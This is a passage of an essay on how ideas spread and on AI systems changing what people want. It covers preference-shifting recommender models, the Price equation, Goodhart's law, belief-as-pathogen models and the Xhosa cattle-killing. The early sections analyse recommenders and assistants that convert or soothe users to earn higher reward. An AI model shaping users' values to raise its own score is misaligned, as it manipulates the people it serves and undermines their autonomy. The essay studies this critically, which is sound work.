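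Carroll and colleagues add a "cognitive state", θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgement. The reward, R_θ(s, a, s′), now depends on θ, so the same event can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. The system's actions can also change θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have.

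Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob gives 10 points to each round in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each round of conspiracy theories. A single round turns him into a believer. As a believer he gives conspiracy theories 100 points and being left alone −100. Over three rounds, the totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

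| Values used for scoring | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

Recommender systems that aim to maximise engagement over time come closest to the middle row, because a click records what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a person can change once and cannot change back. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the long-run average reward is higher after it. A system that looks only one step ahead is not safe either, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the user's disappointment comes later. *Solipsistic Superintelligence* argues that any system that alters what people want "shapes people rather than serving them" when it satisfies the preferences they reveal.

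 The remark, from *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), concerns advanced AI, but it applies equally well to Bob's feed.

### Earlier values or later ones

A system that judges by Bob's original values will leave him alone only if it learns his preferences before he becomes a believer. If he is already a believer, it will keep him one, and try to convert him again if he drifts back to his old views. Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary case, a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man called Charlie. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy habits of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them by himself. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he may repeat the preference that the chatbot has reinforced.

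A system that follows a person's earlier values can even change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one. An assistant that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when values ought to change and an assistant holds them back. The assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user towards it with strength α. The user also learns from a changing environment, at rate w, and the assistant updates its average at rate λ. If the environment changes steadily, the user ends up behind it by

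lag = (α + λ) / (λw) steps.

With their default settings of 0.1 for α, 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. In simulations of a sudden change, users with strongly anchored assistants stayed badly adapted for a long time. They kept using the assistants because user and assistant still agreed with each other. Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the pull whenever a user falls far behind.

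This is a clear account of how values could freeze, but the model assumes that the environment has a best set of values and that users gain by moving towards it. In Trier around 1590, moving towards the values of one's surroundings meant believing in the witches' sabbat, and a citizen 40 steps behind would have treated the neighbours better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, but their remedy requires somebody to know when it is.

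One reason to judge by later values is that people often understand a choice better after living with it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they could not have grasped beforehand. But judging by later values can reward a system for changing them, as in the bottom row of Bob's table, where the system does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her at the start.

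The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves together. No single self then has complete control, but somebody has to choose the weights. If future selves count for much, a system can still gain by producing selves that are easy to please.

### Without the influence

Another option is to ask what the person would have wanted if the system had done nothing. This works well for Bob. But people's values can also develop badly when nobody interferes, and a tutor or therapist who could only serve the values a client would have had anyway would not be much use. The would-be poet shows a further problem, since his ambition was his own and following it still makes him miserable. Carroll and colleagues also try forbidding the system to change how a person's values develop at all, but in most of their examples this leaves doing nothing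 as the only policy.

This test is even harder to apply to ideas in general. We can at least imagine Bob without his feed, but nobody grows up without a language, a family or neighbours. A person who hadn't picked up one set of ideas would have picked up another.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is more cautious. It lets a system influence a person only if every version of that person, before and after the influence, would rate the result at least as highly as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Teaching a child to read might well pass this test, but converting an adult to a new religion probably would not, because the earlier self may object. The rule protects every self from harm, but it too may rule out all influence when the selves disagree sharply. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that it would probably recommend inaction in most real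 situations.

### Preferences about changing

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems will influence what people want whatever their designers intend, so the task is to govern that influence. They propose limits based on "meta-preferences", or preferences about how one's preferences may change. A system should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. It should lead to a result that they endorse afterwards, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. It should also respect a limit that Kanwal and Tran call bounded influence:

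Σₜ d(θₜ with the system, θₜ under the baseline) ≤ B

Here θₜ is the person's expected preferences at time t, d measures how far apart two sets of preferences are, and B is the total change allowed. A second limit caps the difference at any single moment. The baseline is an alternative course of events chosen for comparison, which might be minimal intervention for a feed and a human tutor for an educational program.

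Some evidence suggests that people do have such preferences. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the AI trait respondents disliked most was trying to influence users. But only 18 per cent raised it, and some of them were more worried about bias than about their freedom to decide.

The five limits work better together than separately. Endorsement afterwards has the same weakness as later values, because people who have been thoroughly converted approve of their conversion. Bounded influence at least restricts how thorough the conversion can be. But it limits the amount of change, whatever the direction, so it could stop a good teacher and allow a slow drift into prejudice. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's lives are already heading into addiction or discrimination, and that someone must still decide which changes are improvements.

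Preferences about how one's values may change can also be taught. A sect that teaches its children never to question its doctrines gives them a strong preference of this kind. Respecting that preference would protect the sect's ideas from the reflection that Stanovich recommends.

### A standard that does not depend on preference

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudge while she is tired, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her again the next time she is tired. Many people would approve of the trainer and condemn Bob's feed. But any formula that uses only the numbers gives the same result for both, so the difference must lie in something the numbers don't include.

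*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) proposes judging a change in someone's moral preferences by how it came about. An AI system should follow a "legitimate" change, such as one that reflects careful thought about the information, and may ignore others. This fits many everyday judgements, but it requires knowing why someone's preferences changed, which is often hard even for them to know.

A more ambitious approach asks what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in 2004, and some moral philosophers had earlier appealed to an ideal observer who is fully informed and impartial. Nobody can put a real person in that condition, so someone has to estimate what clear thinking would lead to, and they may well conclude that it leads to the opinions they already hold.

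*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge well-being by what people are able to do and be. The criteria are whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in running the systems that shape their choices. Satisfying a desire that a system induced does not by itself count as flourishing.

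This seems the most useful of the proposals, because an observer can check much of it without first deciding which values are correct. It separates Bob's case from Diana's if his feed misleads him and she can switch her trainer off. It also counts heavily against the witch trials, where suspects could not refuse and the evidence came from torture. But it gives great weight to choice and revision, which are themselves values that some cultures have spread more than others. A monk who vows obedience for life gives up much of his freedom to leave, and he may do so knowingly. Calling the vow a harm overrules what he values on reflection, though the monastery has had years to shape those values.

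## Measuring whether what spreads is what people value

Once people have settled on a standard for what serves them, they can check whether the ideas that spread most also score well by it. The usual tool is the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. As Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear*, it describes how the average of any measurable quantity changes between one set of things and the set that descends from it. A biologist might use it to track the size of stags' antlers, but here the quantity is the value of a post to its hosts.

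### The Price equation

Give each post a number z for its value to its hosts and a number w for the copies it leaves. A bar over a letter means the average across all posts, and Δ means "change in". Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

The left side is the change in average value from one round of copying to the next. On the right, Cov(w, z), which biologists call the selection term, is the covariance of copies and value. It is positive if more valuable posts tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if neither. E(wΔz), the transmission term, is the average change in value from a post to its copies, with much-copied posts counting for more. It measures whether posts get better or worse as people pass them on. Dividing by w̄, the average number of copies, keeps overall growth from affecting the result.

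The numbers in the following example are invented. A platform starts with equal numbers of three kinds of post, and people copy them exactly.

| Kind of post | Value to hosts | Copies in a bad week | Copies in a good week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe that works | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Photograph of a cake | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Quarrel about butter | −1 | 4 | 1 |

The average value at the start is (2 + 0 − 1)/3, or 1/3. In the bad week, four of every six copies are quarrels, and the average falls to (2 + 0 − 4)/6, or −1/3. In the good week, it rises to (6 + 0 − 1)/6, or 5/6. The selection term is −2/3 in the bad week and +1/2 in the good one. The transmission term is zero in both weeks because the copies are exact.

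Now suppose that in the good week people copy carelessly, so every copy is worth half a point less than its original. The transmission term is then −1/2, which cancels the selection term. The average stays at 1/3, so readers are no better off even though the best posts still spread the most.

### Selection or repair

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) uses simulated songs to show how easily people can confuse selection with changes introduced during learning. In each simulation, a thousand singers each learn from five members of the previous generation, and this repeats for twenty generations. The songs grow simpler and more repetitive, which makes them easier to learn. In one version, this happens because singers with simple songs attract more learners. In another, learners choose their models at random but sometimes forget a surprising note and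 replace it with a more predictable one. In the third, learners prefer virtuosos with complicated songs, so selection favours complexity, but they forget so much that the songs become simpler anyway. The graphs of average complexity look almost identical in all three versions.

People who see an idea improve as it spreads may therefore be wrong to credit competition between ideas. In the laboratory, psychologists have passed stories and made-up languages along chains of people, with each person learning only from the one before. Each version is passed on exactly once, so there is no selection, yet regular grammar and musical rhythms still emerge. Nettle takes this as a sign that the changes people make in transmission shape much of culture. The result also fits Sperber's view that people rebuild ideas more than they copy them. If people fix ideas as they repeat them, a population's ideas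 can become more useful even when the less useful ones attract more learners. Exact copying, such as reposting a video, gives people no chance to make these fixes.

Some critics call the equation empty and compare it to the footballer who, when asked how his team will win, says "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know.

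The equation is useful for breaking down changes that have already happened, but it can't forecast next week's posts. Frank (2026) adds in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that the split is purely descriptive, and that interpreting it as cause and effect requires further assumptions.

The bookkeeping also requires data on who copied what from whom. Nettle doubts that such data exist for much of culture, because people influence each other and a song may draw on hundreds of earlier ones. Cultural fitness also depends on when someone measures it. A populist policy, for example, may win many people over when they first hear it but lose them once they have argued about it.

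Online records make the counting easier, but value is still harder to measure. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* (Zhong, Frey and Hilbert, 2022) applied the equation to two years of data from 14,859 communities in the game Minecraft, whose administrators install small programs that act as rules. It found strong selection on rules about administration and about spreading information, which were associated with more successful communities, though other forces made administrative rules less common. But z in this study was how often a community used a type of rule, and a community can recruit and keep players without being good for them.

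### When the standard changes

Suppose that after the bad week people come to enjoy quarrels about butter and value them at +1 instead of −1. The average value of the posts in circulation is then (2 + 0 + 4)/6 = 1, but by the old standard it is still −1/3.

If each week's posts are scored by that week's opinions, the average has risen from 1/3 to 1. In the Price equation, the selection term is still −2/3, and the change of opinion adds 4/3 to the transmission term. The rise doesn't mean the posts improved, because by the new standard their average was already (2 + 0 + 1)/3, or 1, before the quarrels spread. The spread of quarrels therefore lowered the average by the old standard and left it unchanged by the new one.

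Biologists face the same difficulty when a parasite's surroundings change. *Host–parasite coevolution* separates the effects of changes in the parasites and in their hosts by considering how well the new parasites would do on the old hosts. Similarly, we can score the ideas that spread in each week by the old values, and then by the new ones.

### Goodhart's law

People and platforms often choose by popularity because they cannot observe value directly. Suppose a post's popularity is its value plus an error, where the error covers everything else that helps the post spread, such as luck, timing or a famous friend. Popular posts will then tend to be better than average, and choosing only the most popular ones would seem to be better still.

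The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the harm from targeting a measure depends heavily on how often the gap between the measure and the true goal is extreme.

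If value and error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, stronger selection keeps paying off. With both quantities measured in standard deviations from their averages,

expected value = ρ × popularity

where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, posts that are two standard deviations above average in popularity are on average one above in value, and posts that are four above in popularity are two above in value. A weaker correlation makes the gain smaller but does not reverse it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that expected value also keeps rising when value and error are related, as long as value varies more than the error does. They call this case "benign". Something does get lost, because among the top posts the correlation between popularity and value shrinks towards zero. The winners are still better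 than the rest, but popularity is a poor guide to which winner is best.

The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the selected items eventually falls back to the average of all items as selection gets stricter. An earlier essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explains the intuition. If value and error both follow bell curves, extremes of either are so rare that a very high total most likely comes from a fair amount of both. If the error is heavy-tailed, one enormous error is more likely than any such combination. For example, a cake video that reaches a hundred million people probably did so because a film star shared it, and the cake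 may be ordinary.

A little selection still helps in this case, but too much can backfire. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for errors of this kind. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Safely selecting only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.99995. A feed that shows a few dozen posts out of hundreds of millions is far more selective than that. However, the rule assumes a single ranking for everybody and an error unrelated to value.

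That last assumption is the weakest part of the theory. A reader of the essay objected that measures usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. For example, smiling faces are a good sign of happy people, but they would stop being one if somebody filled the world with pictures of smiling faces.

 

When value and error are independent, the worst outcome is to do no better than choosing at random, so another reader thought "catastrophic" too strong a word. But the outcome can be worse than random when value and error are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which items of low value tend to have the largest errors, and the expected value of the selected items falls to the lowest level possible. Something similar could happen if ordinary posts had predictable audiences while the nastiest ones usually reached few people but occasionally reached everybody.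 The most popular posts would then be mostly nasty, even if nastiness did not help a post on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a user whose tastes drift towards whatever a recommender system has shown. They scored 100,000 versions of the system with a test that underestimated this drift, then picked the version with the highest score. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, but the chosen version achieved a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version available. They present this as a simple illustration, not as strong evidence about real platforms.

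Selection can also repeat for many rounds. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors while people decide which ones get computing power. If fitness has an upper limit and every program has some chance of leaving exact copies that go on copying themselves, nearly all programs end up close to the highest fitness they can reach. Their average usefulness then approaches the usefulness of programs at that level, provided that usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and has no catastrophic extremes. So even if fitness and usefulness correlate well across all programs, the programs that take over may not be useful if the very fittest are an exception. Exact digital copies of ideas might meet the copying condition, but ideas that people garble at every retelling would not.

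### When popularity feeds on itself

Popularity can badly mismeasure what people value even when nobody cheats, because people tend to notice what is already popular. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants rated songs by unknown artists that the researchers had ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs got most of the downloads, but which songs did so varied between otherwise identical groups. The researchers also measured the songs' quality in a group that wasn't influenced by earlier downloads, and found that it predicted popularity poorly.

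*Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a mathematical model. When quality has only 10 per cent of the weight in determining what users attend to, and social influence and existing popularity share the rest, good and bad channels can end up with a similar range of popularity.

*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the average in the three-post example. It simulates users who reshare only messages above their own quality threshold, and measures the average quality of messages, weighted by how many users saw each one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Switching from a newest-first feed to a popularity ranking raised the average from 0.409 to 0.481 on a network built like Facebook and from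 0.423 to 0.482 on one built like Twitter. The switch made no difference on a network built like Reddit, where separate communities limit what can spread.

On a network like TikTok, where any message can reach anybody, the average fell from 0.382 to 0.032. The earliest messages gained a lead that later ones could not overcome, so the winners' quality was random rather than low. Across ten runs with the same settings, the average ranged from −0.243 to 0.439. The simulation does not personalise the feed as the real TikTok does, so these figures are weak evidence about that company. But they show that the same ranking rule can help on one network and do great damage on another, even when every user prefers good messages.

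### What an average leaves out

An average can rise while some people suffer badly. Suppose a dieting video is worth 1 point to each of 99 viewers and −50 to one viewer with an eating disorder. Its average value is 0.49, so under the Price equation, its spread would count as a gain. The harm may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Lerman cites evidence that short-video platforms recommend more extreme dieting content to users at risk of eating disorders. Researchers can give severe harms more weight or report results for vulnerable groups separately, but they first need to know who was harmed.

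Rare disasters pose a related problem, because a sample of ordinary posts would probably contain none. Harris shows that even when nearly every program is close to maximum fitness, a tiny chance of one catastrophic program can outweigh everything else in the expected total.

The equation as written here also counts only the value of a post to its hosts. A false rumour about a bakery may entertain everyone who repeats it and ruin the baker, who never repeated it. In Trier, many of those who suffered most from the witchcraft beliefs were suspects, whether or not they held those beliefs. Mathematically, z could include effects on outsiders, but a platform's records of clicks and shares rarely contain them.

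People may also disagree about z. Suppose that half the readers in the three-post example value quarrels at −1 and the other half at +1. During the bad week, the average falls from 1/3 to −1/3 for the readers who dislike quarrels and stays at 1 for those who enjoy them. The average for all readers falls from 2/3 to 1/3, which is not what either group experienced.

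## What has limited harmful ideas, and whether those limits are weakening

When an idea ruins its hosts, that usually limits its spread. The hosts may die before they can teach it to anybody, or notice the damage and give it up. Their neighbours may see what happened and avoid the idea, or may seize their land. These limits can keep ideas roughly in line with people's welfare, but how well they work depends on who learns from whom, how soon the harm appears and how free people are to change their minds.

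### Learning from parents

An idea that passes only from parents to children survives only if its hosts have children and keep them alive. A belief that milk is bad for babies would not last long if it spread only this way. This vertical transmission ties an idea's success in spreading to its hosts' genetic fitness. It protects the hosts' welfare only up to a point, because a belief that made parents miserable without reducing how many of their children survived could be passed down for centuries.

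Biologists have long expected germs that pass from parent to child to be mild for the same reason. *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* (Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild, 2023) presents exceptions from a model in which the hosts evolve too. Hosts that recover faster have fewer children while they are ill, and germs that spread faster kill more hosts. Each side's best strategy depends on the other's, and the two can push each other into a harmful escalation. If every child of an infected parent catches the germ, it can end up deadlier than a germ that never passes from parent to child. Ideas are not germs, but children do resist some of what their parents teach them, so passing from parent to child doesn't guarantee that an idea will be mild.

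Horizontal transmission removes only one of the reasons for an idea to be harmless, and it does not make the idea harmful. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* lists root fungi and gut bacteria among the useful partners that hosts regularly acquire from sources other than their parents. Likewise, a good recipe is just as useful when it comes from a stranger.

How much people learn from their parents varies widely. Fogarty, Creanza and Feldman (2019), in *The life history of learning*, compare the Aka, who hunt and gather in central Africa, with neighbouring farmers. The Aka report learning about 80 per cent of what they know from their parents. Farmers' children learn mostly from other children and other adults, and start learning from them much younger, partly because farm work keeps their parents away. Values and ideologies tend to come from parents even in societies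 where much else doesn't. The experiments in *Context congruence* suggest one reason such habits last. People tended to teach novices what they had learned from experts, and peers what they had learned from peers. Parents may therefore teach their children the opinions they learned from their own parents, even after picking up new ones from friends.

### What a costly idea needs

An idea that reduces the number of its hosts' children can still spread if it wins enough converts. Suppose that people without the idea have an average of one surviving child each, which keeps the population steady, and that the idea cuts this by a share s. All the hosts' children learn the idea, and each of them then converts h other people. The number of hosts grows from one generation to the next if

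(1 − s)(1 + h) > 1.

If an idea reduces the number of children by 20 per cent, four grow up where there would have been five. Those four have to win one convert between them to make up the loss, so the idea spreads if h is more than 25 per cent. If the idea halves the number of children, each child has to win more than one convert, and if it cuts the number by 90 per cent, more than nine. The calculation is different for complete celibacy, because there are no children to do the converting. Monks recruit other people's children, and a monastery can last as long as each monk brings in one successor on average.

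Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, derive a similar condition that allows for a rival idea. In the simplest version, where people meet at random, a rare idea that costs its hosts a share c of their offspring spreads if

c < (T₁ − T₂) / (v(1 − T₂)).

T₁ is the chance that a host converts a non-host when they meet, T₂ is the chance that the non-host converts the host, and v is the share of children who learn from their own parent rather than from another adult. Suppose T₁ is 0.5 and T₂ is 0.4. If all children learn from their parents (v = 1), the idea can spread even if it reduces its hosts' reproductive success by up to about 17 per cent. If only half of them do (v = 0.5), it can spread with a reduction of up to 33 per cent.

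In this model, cooperation burdens the people who practice it and helps others. But the condition for it to spread doesn't depend on how much it helps, so an equally burdensome habit that helped nobody would spread just as easily.

### Second thoughts

People can also give up an idea, often well before it affects how many children they have. Doebeli and Ispolatov (2018), in *A model for the evolutionary diversification of religions*, treat religions as memes that colonise people. They give believers and unbelievers the same birth and death rates, so a religion's success depends only on conversion and loss of faith. They assume, rather than show, that people leave a religion faster as it grows, because large religions tend to develop hierarchies that burden their lower ranks. Under some conditions, the religion then splits into several. The model shows how desertion alone could limit a belief's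 spread without anyone dying from the belief.

People judge ideas best when they can compare the results quickly and easily. Medical treatments are harder to judge because many patients recover whatever they take. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, doubt that selfish memes explain the spread of useless remedies, since people would have to prefer treatments that don't work. They propose instead that patients who take a useless remedy stay ill and keep using it for longer, so more people see and copy them. This can outweigh the number of patients who give up on it. People would then spread the wrong treatment even while trying to choose well.

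People also don't have time to test everything. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* (Santoro, Nascimento and colleagues, 2018) describes harmful customs as a side effect of social learning, which saves people the effort of working things out alone. People are likely to question a custom that conflicts with what they have worked out for themselves, but on most subjects they haven't reached any conclusions of their own.

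Competition between groups is a slower check. If a village's customs leave it hungry or divided, its neighbours may absorb or conquer it, and its customs disappear too. But ideas often spread between groups faster than groups fail. Ellwangen and Bamberg began large witch-hunts modelled on Trier's decades before anyone could have said that Trier had lost out to its neighbours. A group can also succeed by harming others. Kulveit suggests in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that the worst ideologies that last tend to direct their harm outward, so that one group kills another. Competition between groups doesn't discourage this and may reward it.

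People who have seen an idea do damage may also become harder to convince the next time. This learned resistance can spread from person to person like any other idea, and it is central to one of the few mathematical models of a harmful belief.

### A belief modelled as a disease

*Modelling anti-vaccine sentiment as a cultural pathogen* (Mehta and Rosenberg, 2020) defines a cultural pathogen as something people learn from one another that damages a particular aspect of their health, even if it benefits them in other ways. Examples include bloodletting and refusing an effective vaccine.

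Their model tracks how a disease and opposition to its vaccine spread through the same population. Each person is susceptible to the disease, infected or resistant, and is also undecided about the vaccine, against it or in favour of it. Everybody starts out susceptible and undecided. An opponent may turn an undecided person against the vaccine, or the undecided person may independently decide in favour. Opponents can change their minds and favour the vaccine, but people in favour never turn against it, so deciding in favour makes them immune to the opposing belief. Only people in favour take the vaccine.

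Mehta and Rosenberg write C₀ for the number of people one opponent would win over if everybody else were undecided. Opposition persists in the long run if

C₀ > 1 + w/b,

where w is the rate at which undecided people decide in favour and b is the rate at which new, undecided people join the population. If these rates are equal, C₀ has to be above 2. If people decide in favour nine times as fast as newcomers arrive, it has to be above 10. Early persuasion therefore protects a population even if it never converts a single opponent.

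With values typical of measles, the disease and opposition to the vaccine nearly always persist together or disappear together. Polio is less contagious, so vaccine refusal can more easily persist among too few people to keep the disease going.

The harm can also come late. After an early epidemic, the disease may seem to have gone while the number of unvaccinated people who oppose the vaccine slowly grows. In one simulation of 1,000 people, a single new case on day 250 caused no immediate outbreak, but one on day 750 did. For much of that time, opponents could have seen no sign that refusing the vaccine was dangerous.

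Clustering among opponents of vaccination has mixed effects. Mehta and Rosenberg started one simulation with 93 per cent of people immune to measles and 7.5 per cent opposed to vaccination, matching the highest rate of non-medical exemptions among kindergarten children in any US state in 2017–18. When opponents mostly met one another, an epidemic could break out that would not otherwise have happened. But opponents also met fewer undecided people and converted fewer of them, so the epidemic ended sooner.

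Mehta and Rosenberg took the disease's parameter values from medical research, but chose the belief's values to explore what could happen. They also left out one of the main checks on a belief like this, because nobody in the model sees an outbreak and reconsiders. The disease doesn't kill anybody either, so the belief affects the disease without being affected by it.

### How much harm a successful idea can do

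Harm does affect an idea's spread if it removes hosts. Epidemiologists have a simple formula for this, which Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, explain for germs. Adapted to ideas, it is

R = β / (α + γ).

R is the number of new hosts that one host produces in a population of people who don't yet hold the idea. β is the number of people a host converts per year, α is the rate at which the idea's harm removes hosts, and γ is the rate at which hosts abandon the idea. A host stays active for 1/(α + γ) years on average, so R = β/(α + γ).

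The bacteriologist Theobald Smith argued around 1900 that germs should evolve to become harmless, because a dead host infects nobody. This follows if the transmission rate (β), the rate at which the germ kills its hosts (α) and the recovery rate (γ) are independent, since reducing α then always increases R, the average number of people each infected person infects. In the 1980s Roy Anderson and Robert May pointed out that these rates are often connected. A germ that multiplies faster may both infect more people and do more damage, because there is more of it.

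Something similar could be true of a movement that depends on its members' zeal. Asking for one evening a week does members little harm but wins few converts, while asking for their jobs and savings may win many more, but members will burn out or go bankrupt. Suppose the first sacrifices bring in the most converts and later ones fewer and fewer, so that β = 2√α, and that γ = 0.1.

| Harm, α | Converts per year, β | Years active | R |
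|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 9.9 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 9.1 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 5.0 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.9 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 6.32 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

The mildest version keeps its hosts for almost ten years but gives them little reason to recruit anyone. The deadliest loses them in about five weeks. R is highest at α = 0.1, where the movement loses hosts to harm and to abandonment at equal rates. With this curve for β, R always peaks at α = γ, so an idea that people soon tire of can spread more by being more harmful, because it would soon lose them anyway.

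Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021) explain in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* that if transmission keeps rising in proportion to the harm a pathogen does, selection favours the greatest possible harm. Selection favours an intermediate level of harm only if each increase in harm adds less transmission than the last.

*The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes trade-offs of this kind as the dominant explanation for why germs harm their hosts, but the evidence is weaker than that might suggest. Visher and colleagues list several diseases in which germs that cause an intermediate level of harm seem to do best. Kun and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found roughly the predicted relation between transmission and harm, but the result was based on nine studies and was not statistically significant. The classic case is the myxoma virus, which people released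 in Australia to control rabbits. At first it killed nearly all the rabbits it infected, and milder strains then spread. But some very deadly strains still circulate, and as the rabbits became resistant, the virus evolved better ways of suppressing their immune systems.

The trade-off can fail to limit harmful ideas in several ways. Kun and colleagues point out that harm doesn't limit a germ's spread if it comes after the host has finished spreading it. The same must be true of a belief that harms its hosts only after they have told everybody they know. The formula assumes that the dead infect nobody, but books outlive their authors, and a martyr may win more converts than a living preacher. It also assumes that the germ has only one kind of host, whereas ideas may now have machines as hosts too.

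Protecting hosts from harm can also weaken the limit. The vaccine farmers give chickens against Marek's disease prevents the symptoms but not the spread of the virus. Strains that would once have killed their hosts too quickly to spread can now spread among vaccinated birds, and unvaccinated birds die faster. Kun and colleagues don't expect most vaccines to have this effect, but something similar could happen with ideas when families or governments rescue people from the consequences of a bad idea while those people go on promoting it.

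A new idea is much like a new germ. When nearly everyone is still susceptible, spreading fast matters more than keeping hosts alive. Visher and colleagues cite an experiment with bacteria and a virus in which these conditions favoured more harmful strains. An idea can therefore do a lot of damage in its first year, even if the trade-off would eventually make it milder.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

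In April 1856 a Xhosa girl of about fifteen named Nongqawuse went out with a younger girl to scare birds from the fields, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. By her account, they met two men who had died long before. The men told them that the whole nation would rise from the dead if the living killed all their cattle, because people who practised witchcraft had reared the animals with defiled hands. The living were also told not to plant crops, and to prepare by building new houses and cattle-folds and digging new corn pits.

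Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, estimates that about 85 per cent of adult Xhosa men obeyed over the next thirteen months. They killed about 400,000 cattle and destroyed their corn. About 40,000 people starved, and at least as many left home to look for food. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) also gives 40,000 deaths, but puts the number of cattle killed at 300,000 to 400,000. The Xhosa, who had resisted colonial expansion for nearly eighty years, then lost most of their remaining land.

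The prophecy seems less strange given what was already happening to the cattle. Lungsickness, an infectious disease, had arrived in 1853 on a ship carrying Friesian bulls. Infected animals gasped for air, wasted away and died, and one chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. Owners fenced off their herds, drove them into the mountains and burned the surrounding pasture, but the disease could stay hidden in an animal for a long time and break out after the danger seemed over. Many people were already slaughtering their cattle before the disease could kill them. At least five other prophets were active in the affected areas in 1855, and some said that the Russians, who were then fighting Britain in the Crimea, were dead Xhosa warriors on their way home to help.

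Historians have argued about the causes ever since. The colonial governor, Sir George Grey, blamed a plot by the chiefs to start a war. In the 1980s, according to Peires, most Xhosa blamed a plot by Grey. Peires rejects both explanations. He considers lungsickness a necessary but not sufficient cause, since it spread across Africa without the same result elsewhere. He thinks military defeat, lost land and migrant labour had already weakened Xhosa society when the disease arrived, and that the prophecy combined Christian beliefs with older ones.

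Bradford and Qotole (2008), in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)*, translate an exchange about the causes of the cattle-killing from a Xhosa newspaper of 1888. The participants mentioned lungsickness in only one sentence. The Xhosa historian W. W. Gqoba, who began the debate, paid far more attention to malicious poisoning and to the authority of God and Christ. Bradford and Qotole also object to the prominence scholars have given Nongqawuse's uncle Mhlakaza, and place Nongqawuse in a long line of seers, many of them women. Peires had identified Mhlakaza with Wilhelm Goliat, a Christian convert who had worked for an archdeacon. Davies (2007), in *Raising the dead*, tries to disprove this, and suggests that historians might learn more by asking which causes each version of the story has served.

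How much of the disaster to blame on the idea also depends on what the colony did. The prophecy led people to destroy their food, but Bradford and Qotole write that Grey's government took most of Xhosaland, on the false ground that Nongqawuse's followers wanted war, while hungry people scattered in all directions.

### Whether the prophecy died with its hosts

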